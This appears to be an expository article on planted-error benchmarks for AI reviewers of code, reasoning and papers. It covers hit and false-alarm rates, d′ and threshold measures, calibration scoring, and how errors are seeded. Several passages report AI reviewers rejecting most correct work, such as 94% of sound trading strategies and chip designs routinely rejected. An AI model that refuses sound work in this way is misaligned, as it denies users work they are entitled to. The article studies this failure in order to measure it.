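# Measuring calibrated doubt in AI reviewers with planted-error benchmarks

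## What planted-error benchmarks test

A planted-error benchmark tests an AI reviewer, usually a large language model, whose job is to judge whether a piece of work is flawed. An evaluator puts a known flaw into some of the items in a collection, leaves the rest unchanged, and records which items the reviewer rejects. Medical journals ran tests like this on human referees in the 1990s, and software engineers did something similar with their own testers in the 1970s.

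Model reviewers mostly check reasoning chains, computer code and documents, especially scientific papers. A reasoning chain is the written-out steps that lead from a problem to an answer. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), models search such chains for a bad step, and their objections range from faulty arithmetic to a misread question. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a code reviewer at OpenAI that reads every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) inside the company and by October 2025 was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe machine peer review of papers as having reached "production scale" in 2026. In all three cases the model stands in for a human reader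 who has less and less time to look, so it matters how reliable its approval is.

### Why evaluators plant errors

It is hard to test reviewers on natural errors, meaning flaws that an author made unintentionally and somebody found later, because almost nobody has a complete list of them. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) review the possible sources in *FLAWS*, a benchmark built on machine-learning papers. Authors who withdraw a preprint often leave a note that doesn't specify the error. Comments on public discussion sites can rest on a misreading. One team used hand labelling, which is reliable but slow, and found 91 errors in 83 papers.

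Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's code reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed. When the reviewer had more time and raised something new, the test could not settle whether the new finding was right. With labels like these, an evaluator can count how many known errors a reviewer caught, but not the errors that everyone missed, including the human labellers.

Planting errors in a paper lets the evaluator count the ones a reviewer misses, because the evaluator knows what each error is and where it sits. Zubeldia and colleagues made four versions of each of 30 preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. One version had no planted errors, and each of the other three had up to four, at most one each in the mathematics, the numbers, the citations and the general argument. The errors ranged from subtle (a flipped sign on a minor term) to blatant (an abstract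 that contradicts the body of the paper), and there were 357 in total.

It settles only half the problem, though. The evaluator knows about the planted flaw and may know nothing about the flaws that were there before. Xi and colleagues restricted themselves to papers accepted at a major conference partly for this reason: a model that picks out a genuine mistake instead of the planted one would lose marks for being right. How far this can distort a result is clear from *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of models that check answers against source passages. Some answers had avoided a false claim that the experimenters had induced, and so counted as clean. The models flagged a number of them anyway. When people went through 25 of these apparent false alarms, 22 turned out to contain some other real error, two had the wrong label, one was unclear, and none was a genuine false alarm. (With only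 25 cases, the true share of genuine ones could still be around 12%.)

Planted errors may also be the wrong sort of error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in papers and acknowledges that they may not resemble the errors in real papers. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests reviewers of the code that describes computer chips, found that artificially mutated designs hid reviewers' misses, and it recommends using real defects where possible. Planting errors therefore provides a known answer but makes the test somewhat less realistic.

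### Hits and false alarms

Because an evaluator knows where the errors are, they can measure the hit rate, which is the share of flawed items that the reviewer rejects. The hit rate is close to worthless on its own, because a reviewer that rejects everything unread scores 100%.

The measurement depends on correct controls, which are pieces of work believed to be free of flaws and included to see whether the reviewer accepts them. Each verdict then falls into one of four cells. The counts below are the open-prompt results from *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026), in which models audited simulations of trading strategies on past market data. The test set had 48 flawed items and 48 clean ones, all in the form of code.

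| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed work** | hit: 35 | miss: 13 |
| **Correct work** | false alarm: 45 | correct acceptance: 3 |

Under this prompt, the reviewer had a hit rate of 73% (top row), which looks decent on its own, but it also rejected 94% of the correct items, its false-alarm rate (bottom row). Because it rejected sound strategies more often than flawed ones, a rejection was, if anything, evidence that the strategy was sound.

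The problem remains even when results are stronger. In the same benchmark, three of the four models tied at a hit rate of 100%, but their false-alarm rates spanned 79 percentage points. *RTLReviewBench* also reports in its subtitle that models rarely miss bugs but "routinely reject" correct designs, and it identifies false rejection as the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable.

Evaluators who plant errors without clean controls usually know that a model can raise its score by flagging more passages, and they try to limit this. Xi and colleagues let each model return at most ten suspect passages, since a model that returned the whole paper would always succeed. The number of guesses still made a large difference for GPT 5, the best of the five models, which located 9% of the planted errors when only its top guess counted, 19% with three guesses and 39% with ten. In OpenAI's *LLM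 Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and rated critiques of it. Longer critiques tend to earn better marks for catching problems, so the contractors also rated whether a critique contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

Those measures limit the reward for indiscriminate complaint, but they don't show whether the model would have accepted a sound paper. Of eleven earlier peer-review systems and benchmarks that Zubeldia and colleagues compared with their own, one had a full check on clean papers and one had a partial check. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* states that it has no such check.

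Even both rates together don't fix what a rejection means in use. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all submitted work that is flawed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) works this out for reviewers of short programs. If 10% of programs are defective, 34.7% of the rejections under one of its prompts would land on correct code. If 30% are defective, the figure drops to 12.1%. The reviewers are identical in the two cases. Write *b* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, and the share of rejections that are mistaken is

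(1 − *b*)*F* / [(1 − *b*)*F* + *bH*].

Both percentages follow from a false-alarm rate about one seventeenth of the hit rate. Even at that ratio, about one rejection in three is wrong when the base rate is 10%.

### The two parts of calibrated doubt

What one would like from a reviewer is calibrated doubt, and this has two parts that are easy to run together.

The first is a well-placed threshold, meaning how much evidence of a flaw a reviewer needs before it rejects the work. This is separate from sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer tells flawed work from correct work (the next section gives the formulas for both). Two reviewers can be equally sensitive even if one rejects work on much weaker evidence than the other. Which threshold is better depends on the base rate of flawed work and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

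Trębacz and colleagues write the costs down. A finding is worth raising when the chance that it is correct, times the cost it saves, exceeds the cost of having a person check it plus the chance that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. Call the chance of being correct *p*, the saving *S*, the checking cost *V* and the false-alarm damage *A*. The condition is *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*A* > 0, which rearranges to

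*p* > (*V* + *A*) / (*S* + *A*).

Suppose checking a reported bug takes an hour and a false alarm wastes one more. If catching a real bug would save ten hours, the reviewer should report it when the chance of being right is above 18%. If catching it would save only two hours, the threshold rises to 67%. The right amount of suspicion therefore depends on the consequences of missed bugs and false alarms. OpenAI wants different amounts from its own systems. The reviewer that developers see misses some real bugs to keep false alarms down, while the automated checks used in training are allowed to be over-sensitive.

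The second part is truthful stated confidence. Stated confidence is the probability or score that a reviewer attaches to its own verdict, and it is truthful if about nine in ten of the verdicts given at 90% are right.

A reviewer can state its confidence accurately but set a bad threshold for acting on it, or the reverse. Suppose a parent keeps a child home from school at every sniffle, and each time says, accurately, that the chance of a real illness is about one in twenty. The parent's threshold is too low, so the child misses a lot of school. Now suppose a mechanic fails roughly the cars that ought to fail, given what an inspection can show, but calls every verdict certain when one in five is wrong. The mechanic's threshold may be as good as it can be, but the customer can't tell which verdicts deserve a second opinion.

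A hit rate and a false-alarm rate can reveal the parent's fault but not the mechanic's. To detect the mechanic's, the evaluator must also collect the stated confidence and compare it with the outcomes. In practice the two parts are connected, because the formula above needs a value for *p*, and someone who takes that value from an overconfident reviewer will raise too many findings.

### Human referees and seeded software

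The best-known human precedent is an experiment by Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn, first reported in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* and published as *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998). They took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and none commented on more than five.

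Godlee and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether it helps to hide the authors' names or to make reviewers sign their reports. Neither changed detection, and the group averages all lay between 1.7 and 2.1 weaknesses. But reviewers who did not know the authors' identities were less likely to recommend rejection, with an odds ratio of 0.5. If half of the informed reviewers had recommended rejection, that ratio would mean a third of the blinded ones did. The confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 means no effect, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, it looks as though blinding changed the reviewers' threshold for recommending rejection without changing how many weaknesses they detected.

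Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received three test papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors, and some had training in between. On average they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. According to a later Cochrane review, training "may slightly improve" the detection of errors.

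The planted error that reviewers caught most often was biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the paper had identified it, against fewer than 40% of those who did not, so finding the flaw was loosely associated with rejection. Up to 40% of the rejecters had missed it and must have had other reasons, good or bad. A benchmark that records only the verdict would still count their rejections as successful detections.

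Both experiments gave reviewers only flawed papers, so the results fill the top row of the table but not the bottom. The blinded reviewers in the 1998 study might also have been kinder to the original paper, which would count in their favour, but the study didn't test this.

Software engineers planted errors for a different purpose, to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s to do this by seeding the program with known faults and counting how many the testers find. Pfleeger (1998) explains the reasoning in *Software Quality*. If testers find 70 of 100 seeded faults, they have probably found about 70% of the real ones, and 30% remain. With *S* faults seeded, *s* of those found, and *n* real faults found, the estimated total number of real faults is *Sn*/*s*.

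The idea of planting errors came from wildlife biology, where researchers tag some animals, release them, and count how many turn up in the next catch. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, gives an example with 80 real errors and 20 seeded ones, in which a tester finds 25 errors in total. The estimate of real errors is exactly 80 if five of those 25 are seeded, but it drops by 17, to 63, if six are.

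A planted-error benchmark uses seeded errors to learn about the tester, whereas Mills used them to learn about the program. Both methods assume that seeded errors are about as hard to find as real ones. According to the Air Force report, this may not hold, because some errors are obvious to any tester and others are consistently hard to find. Pfleeger adds that one can't make the seeded faults typical without knowing what the typical faults are, which the testing was supposed to reveal.

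### The reviewer or the task

Even if a benchmark has good planted errors, clean controls and a record of stated confidence, a high score might show only how the model handles that material under that prompt, not that it is a careful reviewer in general.

Some results give reason to suspect the narrower reading. Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same long instructions in two fields, and it caught 61% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 37% when given the long instructions. Most of the twelve systems they tested had false-alarm rates below 10%. That is hard to reconcile with the chip-design reviewers that routinely rejected correct work, although the two benchmarks define a false alarm differently.

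Human reviewers are not obviously more consistent than AI reviewers. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers each read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference, and reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version.

However, some differences between reviews do seem to come from the individual reviewer. Callaham and Waeckerle, also at the 1997 Peer Review Congress, analysed editors' ratings of 2,220 reviews by 526 reviewers. After they accounted for the manuscript and the editor, the reviewer's own attributes explained 41% of the remaining variation. But the ratings measured the quality of reviews, and a reviewer can be consistently good without being consistently doubtful. Auditors have tried to measure doubt itself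 with questionnaires for professional skepticism, and a later section discusses the results.

Such a questionnaire is designed to measure a disposition, which here means a tendency to doubt that stays similar across tasks and settings and that ability does not explain. The following sections examine whether a benchmark score can reveal a disposition in a model or describes only how the reviewer behaves on that task. A company that tests a reviewer on Python functions and then uses it to read contracts is assuming that the score reveals a disposition.

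## Scoring detection, false alarms and the threshold for rejecting work

Signal detection theory gives an evaluator separate measures of a reviewer's threshold and sensitivity, both calculated from just the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s to study how people detect faint sights and sounds.

Suppose hypothetical reviewer A rejects 90% of flawed work and 50% of correct work, while reviewer B rejects 70% of flawed work and 10% of correct work. A catches more errors but also rejects more correct work. It isn't obvious from these rates which reviewer is more skilled, or how much of the difference comes from A being more willing to reject.

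### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory assumes that a reviewer's evidence of a flaw in a piece of work can be treated as a single number. The reviewer rejects the work when that number is above a cutoff. Flawed work tends to give higher numbers, but the two groups overlap, because a correct proof may contain an odd-looking step and a flipped sign may leave hardly any trace. The numbers can be drawn as two overlapping bell curves, with correct work on the left and flawed work on the right. The hit rate is the share of flawed work above the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct work above it.

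Moving the cutoff raises or lowers both rates together. A reviewer can raise its hit rate while lowering its false-alarm rate only if the curves overlap less, so the distance between the curves, usually called d′ ("d-prime"), is a natural measure of sensitivity.

To calculate it, assume that both curves have the same standard deviation, use that as the unit, and put zero at the average for correct work. The average for flawed work is then at d′, and the cutoff is at some point *k*. The function *z* turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it. For example, *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.7) = 0.52, *z*(0.9) = 1.28 and *z*(0.1) = −1.28. If a share *F* of correct work lies above the cutoff, then *k* = −*z*(*F*). If a share *H* of flawed work lies above it, then d′ − *k* = *z*(*H*). Adding the two equations gives

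d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The curves cross halfway between their averages, at d′/2, where the evidence favours neither verdict. The threshold *c* is the distance from this crossing point to the cutoff, *k* − d′/2, which works out to

*c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

If *c* is negative, the reviewer rejects some work even though the evidence leans towards its being correct. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) warn in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that some authors leave out the minus sign, so it is worth checking which sign convention a published *c* uses.

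A has a d′ of 1.28 and a *c* of −0.64, while B has a d′ of 1.81 and a *c* of 0.38. B is the more sensitive reviewer as measured by d′, and A's higher hit rate comes from its low threshold. If B lowered its threshold until it also rejected half of all correct work, it would catch 96% of flawed work, compared with A's 90%.

### What can distort d′ and *c*

An evaluator can't check the equal-variance assumption, that both curves have the same standard deviation, from verdicts alone, because verdicts give only two rates and the formulas have already used both. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the check needs graded ratings. Each level of confidence then serves as a cutoff with its own hit and false-alarm rates, and the evaluator can plot *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) for all the cutoffs. The slope of the line is the standard deviation for correct work divided by that for flawed work, so it should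 be 1 if the assumption holds.

The line through A's and B's points has a slope of 0.59. If the evidence from flawed work has about 1.7 times the spread of the evidence from correct work, A and B could be the same reviewer using two different cutoffs, and the half-point gap in d′ would not reflect a difference in skill. A wider spread for flawed work is plausible, since planted errors can range from subtle to blatant. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, some as low as 0.52, although the models there were answering factual questions and their correct answers had the wider spread.

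The threshold measure, *c*, depends on which errors the evaluator planted. Suppose B moves to a benchmark with the same correct controls but more blatant errors, so that the average for flawed work is 3 instead of 1.81. B keeps the same cutoff and still rejects 10% of correct work, but it now catches 96% of the flawed work, and its *c* falls from 0.38 to −0.22. B now appears ready to reject work rather than cautious about it, although it reviews the same way as before. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that, for this reason, thresholds estimated from yes/no labels are not comparable across benchmarks. They wrote a test in which a rule computes the strength of the evidence for every question, which gives all models a common zero point. It is hard to see how to do that for errors in a scientific paper, so *c* is most safely compared between reviewers or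 prompts tested on the same items.

If a reviewer catches every planted error, d′ is infinite because *z*(1) is infinite. One common fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of flawed and correct items. Another replaces a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n* and a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of items of that kind. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the log-linear correction may be more satisfactory, and its advocates apply it to every result, not only to extreme ones.

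Either fix gives a finite number, but for a reviewer with a perfect hit rate that number depends heavily on test size. With the log-linear correction, catching 20 errors out of 20 gives *z*(*H*) = 1.98, and catching 500 out of 500 gives 3.09. The larger test therefore adds 1.1 to d′ and lowers *c* by about 0.55. Several benchmarks in this field have reviewers with hit rates at or near 100%, so their d′ values deserve some suspicion.

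### Accuracy, F1 and weighted scores

Most benchmarks report one number per reviewer. The table gives several such numbers for A, for B and for a reviewer that accepts all work without reading it.

| Score | A | B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, half of items flawed | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy, 5% of items flawed | 52% | 89% | 95% |
| ProcessBench's F1 | 64% | 79% | 0% |
| *H* − *F* | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
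| *H* − 1.9*F* | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0 |

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, changes with the mix of items. When 5% of the work is flawed, the reviewer that accepts everything without checking has higher accuracy than the other two. Averaging the accuracy on flawed work and the accuracy on correct work fixes this, but it still doesn't show which kind of mistake a reviewer makes. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two models that decide whether to call a software tool had nearly the same averaged accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time, whether or not it was needed.

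A change of threshold can also look like a loss of skill when only accuracy is reported. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% when a detailed account of supposed checks came with each recommendation. But d′ was 2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it, while *c* moved from −0.94 to −1.59. Someone who saw only the accuracy might look for a more capable model, when the reviewers needed a different threshold.

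The F1 in the table comes from a benchmark of worked solutions to mathematics problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, ask a model to name the earliest wrong step in a solution or to conclude that every step is right. They calculate the accuracy on erroneous solutions, *a*₁, and on correct ones, *a*₂, and combine them with the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*a*₁*a*₂ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂).

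(Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is a different score.) Zheng and colleagues chose this rule to balance excessive criticism against failure to find errors. It does this fairly well because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, and a model gets zero for rejecting everything or accepting everything. The score also doesn't depend on the share of flawed items, which is about 65% in ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses it to score its models.

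However, F1 stays the same if the two accuracies are swapped. A reviewer that catches 90% of flawed work and rejects 30% of correct work has the same F1 as B, 79%, and the same d′, but its *c* is −0.38 instead of 0.38. On ProcessBench's Olympiad problems, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B both have an F1 of 46.7%, but the first wrongly objects to 30% of the correct solutions and the second to only 6%.

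ProcessBench also counts a rejection as a failure if the model points to the wrong step, so its accuracy on erroneous solutions is lower than the hit rate. Using that accuracy to calculate d′ would mix skill at locating errors with skill at detecting them.

F1 can change little even when a new threshold greatly reduces false alarms, as one comparison in Zheng and colleagues' results shows. Some of the models they tested give each step a score, so somebody has to choose the score below which a step counts as wrong. For two such models, they chose the cutoff with the best F1 on grade-school problems and used it everywhere. On the Olympiad problems, the smaller of the two accepted just 26% of correct solutions. With a cutoff chosen for those problems, it accepted 47.5%, and its accuracy on erroneous solutions was practically unchanged (15.4% before, 15.3% after). The better cutoff would keep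 about a fifth of all correct solutions from being rejected, yet F1 rises only from 19.3% to 23.1%.

The last two rows of the table are versions of a weighted score, *H* − λ*F*, in which λ is the number of points deducted for a false alarm. Medical statisticians call it Youden's index when λ = 1. Stanislaw and Todorov correctly object that *H* − *F* mixes sensitivity with threshold. If B lowered its cutoff to reject half of all correct work, its score would fall from 0.60 to 0.46 with no loss of sensitivity, so the score is a poor measure of skill. The mixing seems fine for choosing a reviewer, though, because both kinds of mistake affect the user. But λ has to be right for that purpose, and a benchmark that reports *H* − *F* has already set it to 1.

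### Finding the threshold from costs

The right λ follows from the costs of error and the base rate. Let *C*_miss be the cost of accepting flawed work and *C*_FA the cost of rejecting correct work, and let *p* be the probability that a given item is flawed. If checking a report costs nothing, the rule from OpenAI's code reviewers in the previous section reduces to rejecting when

*p* > *C*_FA / (*C*_FA + *C*_miss).

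The cutoff is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 9% when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. It depends only on how bad each mistake is, but *p* depends on the base rate. Suppose a reviewer notices something that is three times as common in flawed work as in correct work. If half of all work is flawed, the odds of a flaw are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If 5% of all work is flawed, the odds are 3 to 19, a probability of 14%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should reject the work in the first case and accept it in the second, even though the evidence is the same.

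The proportion of flawed items strongly affects how often reviewers A and B are right when they reject work. If 50 of 1,000 items are flawed, A rejects 45 of the flawed items and 475 of the correct ones, so about 9% of its rejections are of flawed work. B rejects 35 flawed items and 95 correct ones, which raises the share to about 27%. On a benchmark where 500 of the 1,000 items are flawed, the figures would be 64% for A and 88% for B, and both reviewers would look trustworthy.

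Suppose a company considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, so it gives each miss ten penalty points and each false alarm one. It tests both reviewers on a benchmark of 1,000 items, half of them flawed. A gets 750 points and B gets 1,550, so the company picks A. In use, only 5% of the work is flawed, and A gets 525 points per 1,000 items while B gets 245. Accepting everything unread would get 500, so the company would do better with no reviewer than with A.

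The weighted score gives the same answer if λ takes the base rate *b* into account. Compared with accepting everything, a reviewer saves *bHC*_miss per item and adds (1 − *b*)*FC*_FA in false alarms. Dividing by *bC*_miss turns the difference into *H* − λ*F*, with

λ = (1 − *b*)*C*_FA / (*bC*_miss).

A is the better choice whenever λ is below 0.5. For the company in the example, λ is 0.1 on the benchmark and 1.9 in use, so A is better on the benchmark but not in use. On a benchmark where half the work is flawed, A is better if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. At a 5% base rate, a miss would have to be more than 38 times as bad.

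Under the equal-variance assumption, the ratio of the two curves' heights at threshold *c* is e^(*c*d′). The reviewer should reject work when the ratio is above λ, so the best threshold is where the ratio equals λ, which gives *c* = ln(λ)/d′. For B in use, this is 0.36, very close to its actual 0.38. For A it is 0.50, far from its actual −0.64. Moving A's threshold to 0.50 would reduce the total penalty for its mistakes from 525 units to about 340, so much of A's trouble comes from its threshold, though B would still be the better reviewer.

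The same arithmetic affects how published results should be read. Chen and colleagues calculate the expected loss for 1,000 items, half of them flawed. In their data, adding the detailed account to a recommendation prevents 7 misses and causes 105 extra false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. At a 5% base rate, the same hit and false-alarm rates would mean 0.7 fewer misses and about 200 more false alarms. A miss would then have to be about 285 times as bad as a false alarm to justify adding the account.

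A user might tell the reviewer the base rate. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this on a different judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The stated rate moved the models' answers in the right direction, but by an amount that could not be predicted from the rate itself. Laubrock told six models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal judge would raise its log-odds that a text came from an AI by ln 16, or 2.77. Before the training that turns them into assistants, the models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After it, five of the six shifted too far, by 3.67 to 10.93. The shift also depended on how the rate was worded, and for one model, naming the human share first cut it from 10.65 to 5.61.

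### Scoring stated confidence

To score a reviewer's stated confidence, an evaluator can convert it into the probability *q* that the work is flawed. A rejection at 90% confidence means *q* = 0.9, and an acceptance at 90% means *q* = 0.1. The outcome *y* is 1 if the work is flawed and 0 if it is correct. The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *y*)² over all items. A perfect score is 0, and a reviewer that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

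If items are grouped by stated probability, the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared distance between a group's stated probability and its observed share of flawed work. Resolution is the average squared distance between that share and the overall base rate, *b*. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which depends only on the benchmark.

Expected calibration error measures only the gap between stated probabilities and observed error rates. The evaluator sorts the items into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, the evaluator takes the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of items that are really flawed, then averages these differences across bins, weighting each bin by its number of items.

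On a benchmark where half the items are flawed, 64% of the items that A rejects are flawed, as are 17% of those it accepts. For B, the figures are 88% and 25%. Suppose A and B state exactly these percentages as their probabilities that an item is flawed, and a third reviewer answers 50% every time. All three have a calibration error of zero, even though the third gives the user no information about which items are flawed. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.20 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.25 for the third reviewer, which sensibly ranks B first and the third reviewer last.

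Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose B keeps its two stated probabilities in a setting where 5% of work is flawed. It will still give rejected work an 88% chance of being flawed, when 27% of it is, and accepted work a 25% chance, when less than 2% of it is. Its calibration error rises from zero to 0.28. Good calibration on a half-flawed benchmark therefore shows only that the reviewer is calibrated for that mix, which hardly any workplace has.

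Cacioli argues more generally that calibration error mixes up sensitivity and bias, and ran a preregistered study to test how the two behave in language models. Three models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model picks its words), for a total of 168,000 trials. The task was to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer as evidence. The study measured sensitivity by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

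Raising the temperature changed both sensitivity and the threshold, although the hypothesis was that it would move only the threshold, like a change in payoffs for a human subject. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and the set of questions. The threshold rose from about −2.88 to about −1.40 across the range of models and temperatures, meaning the models were less ready to treat an answer as right. They also got worse at answering, with one falling from 59.2% correct to 33.6%. Cacioli's explanation is that a higher temperature spreads out the log-probabilities, which separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly without adding any knowledge. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to use temperature to make a reviewer stricter or more lenient, because the setting alters the answers along with the threshold.

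The study's main example against calibration error is less convincing. At a temperature of 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct looks better calibrated than Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a calibration error of 0.089 against 0.112. Cacioli replies that Mistral discriminates better, with a sensitivity of 1.97 against Llama's 1.39 on a version of d′ that allows for unequal variances. But Mistral's figure depends on how the data are grouped, and Cacioli reports that a range of 1.45 to 1.59 is probably more reliable. The AUC, which hardly depends on the grouping, is higher for Llama (0.773) than for Mistral (0.713). The general argument against calibration error still holds without this example, since a reviewer that always answers 50% can have perfect calibration and no sensitivity.

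The absolute numbers also call for caution. All three models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and none was reviewing anyone else's work. A human check found that the automatic scoring had marked 30.1% of right answers as wrong, mostly because the list of accepted answers was incomplete or the model was too wordy. Cacioli argues that this affects all conditions alike, so the comparisons remain valid. That may be true for one model at different temperatures, but it is less clear for two models that differ in wordiness, and a gap of 0.023 in calibration error could easily come from the scoring.

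## How errors are planted in reasoning, code and documents

A reviewer's hit rate depends partly on how hard the planted errors are made to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* started with errors so basic that models found nearly all of them. Producing errors that the models missed took several more rounds and required deleting text from the papers as well as altering it. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors in the final batch, but it might have caught 40 or 95 in a different one.

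### From sound work to a known flaw

Evaluators follow roughly the same steps for reasoning, code and documents. They choose a piece of work that is probably sound, change something in it, remove clues that would give the change away, confirm that the result is a flaw a reader could detect, and record where it is.

Removing clues to a planted error can conflict with keeping it detectable. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026), which proposes tests of this kind for physics papers, gives flipping a sign or halving an equation as examples of simple edits. Such an edit often contradicts the next line of the derivation, so a reviewer can spot it without understanding any physics. The proposal therefore recommends errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, such as the wrong dispersion relation (the formula linking a wave's frequency to its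 wavelength). But each inconsistency the evaluator removes also leaves a careful reader with less evidence of the error. If the evaluator removes enough of them, the edited paper simply makes a different and defensible assumption, which the proposal warns evaluators to rule out.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a checklist to screen planted errors. Gemini 3 Flash wrote errors into 74 papers from eight subject areas, ranging from econometrics to genomics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each error against four criteria: the altered passage reads as well formed by itself; there is something specific to judge it against, usually elsewhere in the paper; the change contradicts that; and the change is more than a typo or a cosmetic edit, such as renaming the index of a sum. Errors that met all four criteria were kept, which left 3,365 of the 3,670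 generated.

One of the researchers then checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two not errors at all, and five ambiguous. One kind of edit was garbled. For example, a change to "5 × 10⁻⁶" produced "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶", which looks wrong even without reading the rest of the paper. The best system caught 71.6% of all the planted errors. If the audit's proportions hold throughout, it caught between about 66% of the valid errors, if it also flagged every invalid or ambiguous edit because it looked odd, and about 87%, if it flagged none of those edits.

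### Reasoning chains

The best-known benchmarks for reasoning chains use mistakes that language models made on their own, not planted errors. Tyen and colleagues built BIG-Bench Mistake in 2024 from a language model's mistakes in five kinds of puzzle, and a reviewer has to find the first wrong step. ProcessBench does the same for mathematics, with 3,400 solutions written by language models. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each flawed solution.

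Natural errors like these are realistic by definition, but people have to label them, and the collection gets easier as reviewers improve. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran BIG-Bench Mistake on models from 2025, with the older GPT-4 as a baseline. The table gives the percentage of chains in which each model located the error.

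| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B (instruct) | Qwen3-30B (thinking) | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing nested brackets | 17 | 15 | 38 | 74 | 89 |
| Logical deduction | 41 | 57 | 77 | 78 | 83 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44 | 76 | 76 | 91 | 91 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62 | 83 | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| Word sorting | 35 | 3 | 51 | 51 | 64 |

The two Qwen3 models are closely related, but only the "thinking" one was trained to reason at length before answering. That training makes almost no difference for arithmetic and a huge difference for word sorting, which would be surprising if error-finding were a single skill. o3 scores above 80% on four of the five tasks, so the benchmark has little room left to separate strong reviewers. Evaluators can plant errors as hard as they are able to devise, but they can't obtain harder natural mistakes on demand.

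von Recum and colleagues also planted errors themselves, to see whether a model notices a mistake in its own reasoning. They chose problems that all nine of their models could solve and tampered with each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. In one condition they added a wrong step, and in another they inserted a false mathematical fact. The model then continued from there. In most cases the models still reached the right answer, although early changes did more harm than late ones.

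A different model wrote the wrong steps, so the model under test might have noticed the change of author rather than the error. To measure the effect of that change alone, the researchers ran a separate condition in which the other model added a step with no intended error. They also reworded whole chains of reasoning without changing the content. The rewording removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and lowered accuracy, so wording alone can affect how well a model checks its reasoning.

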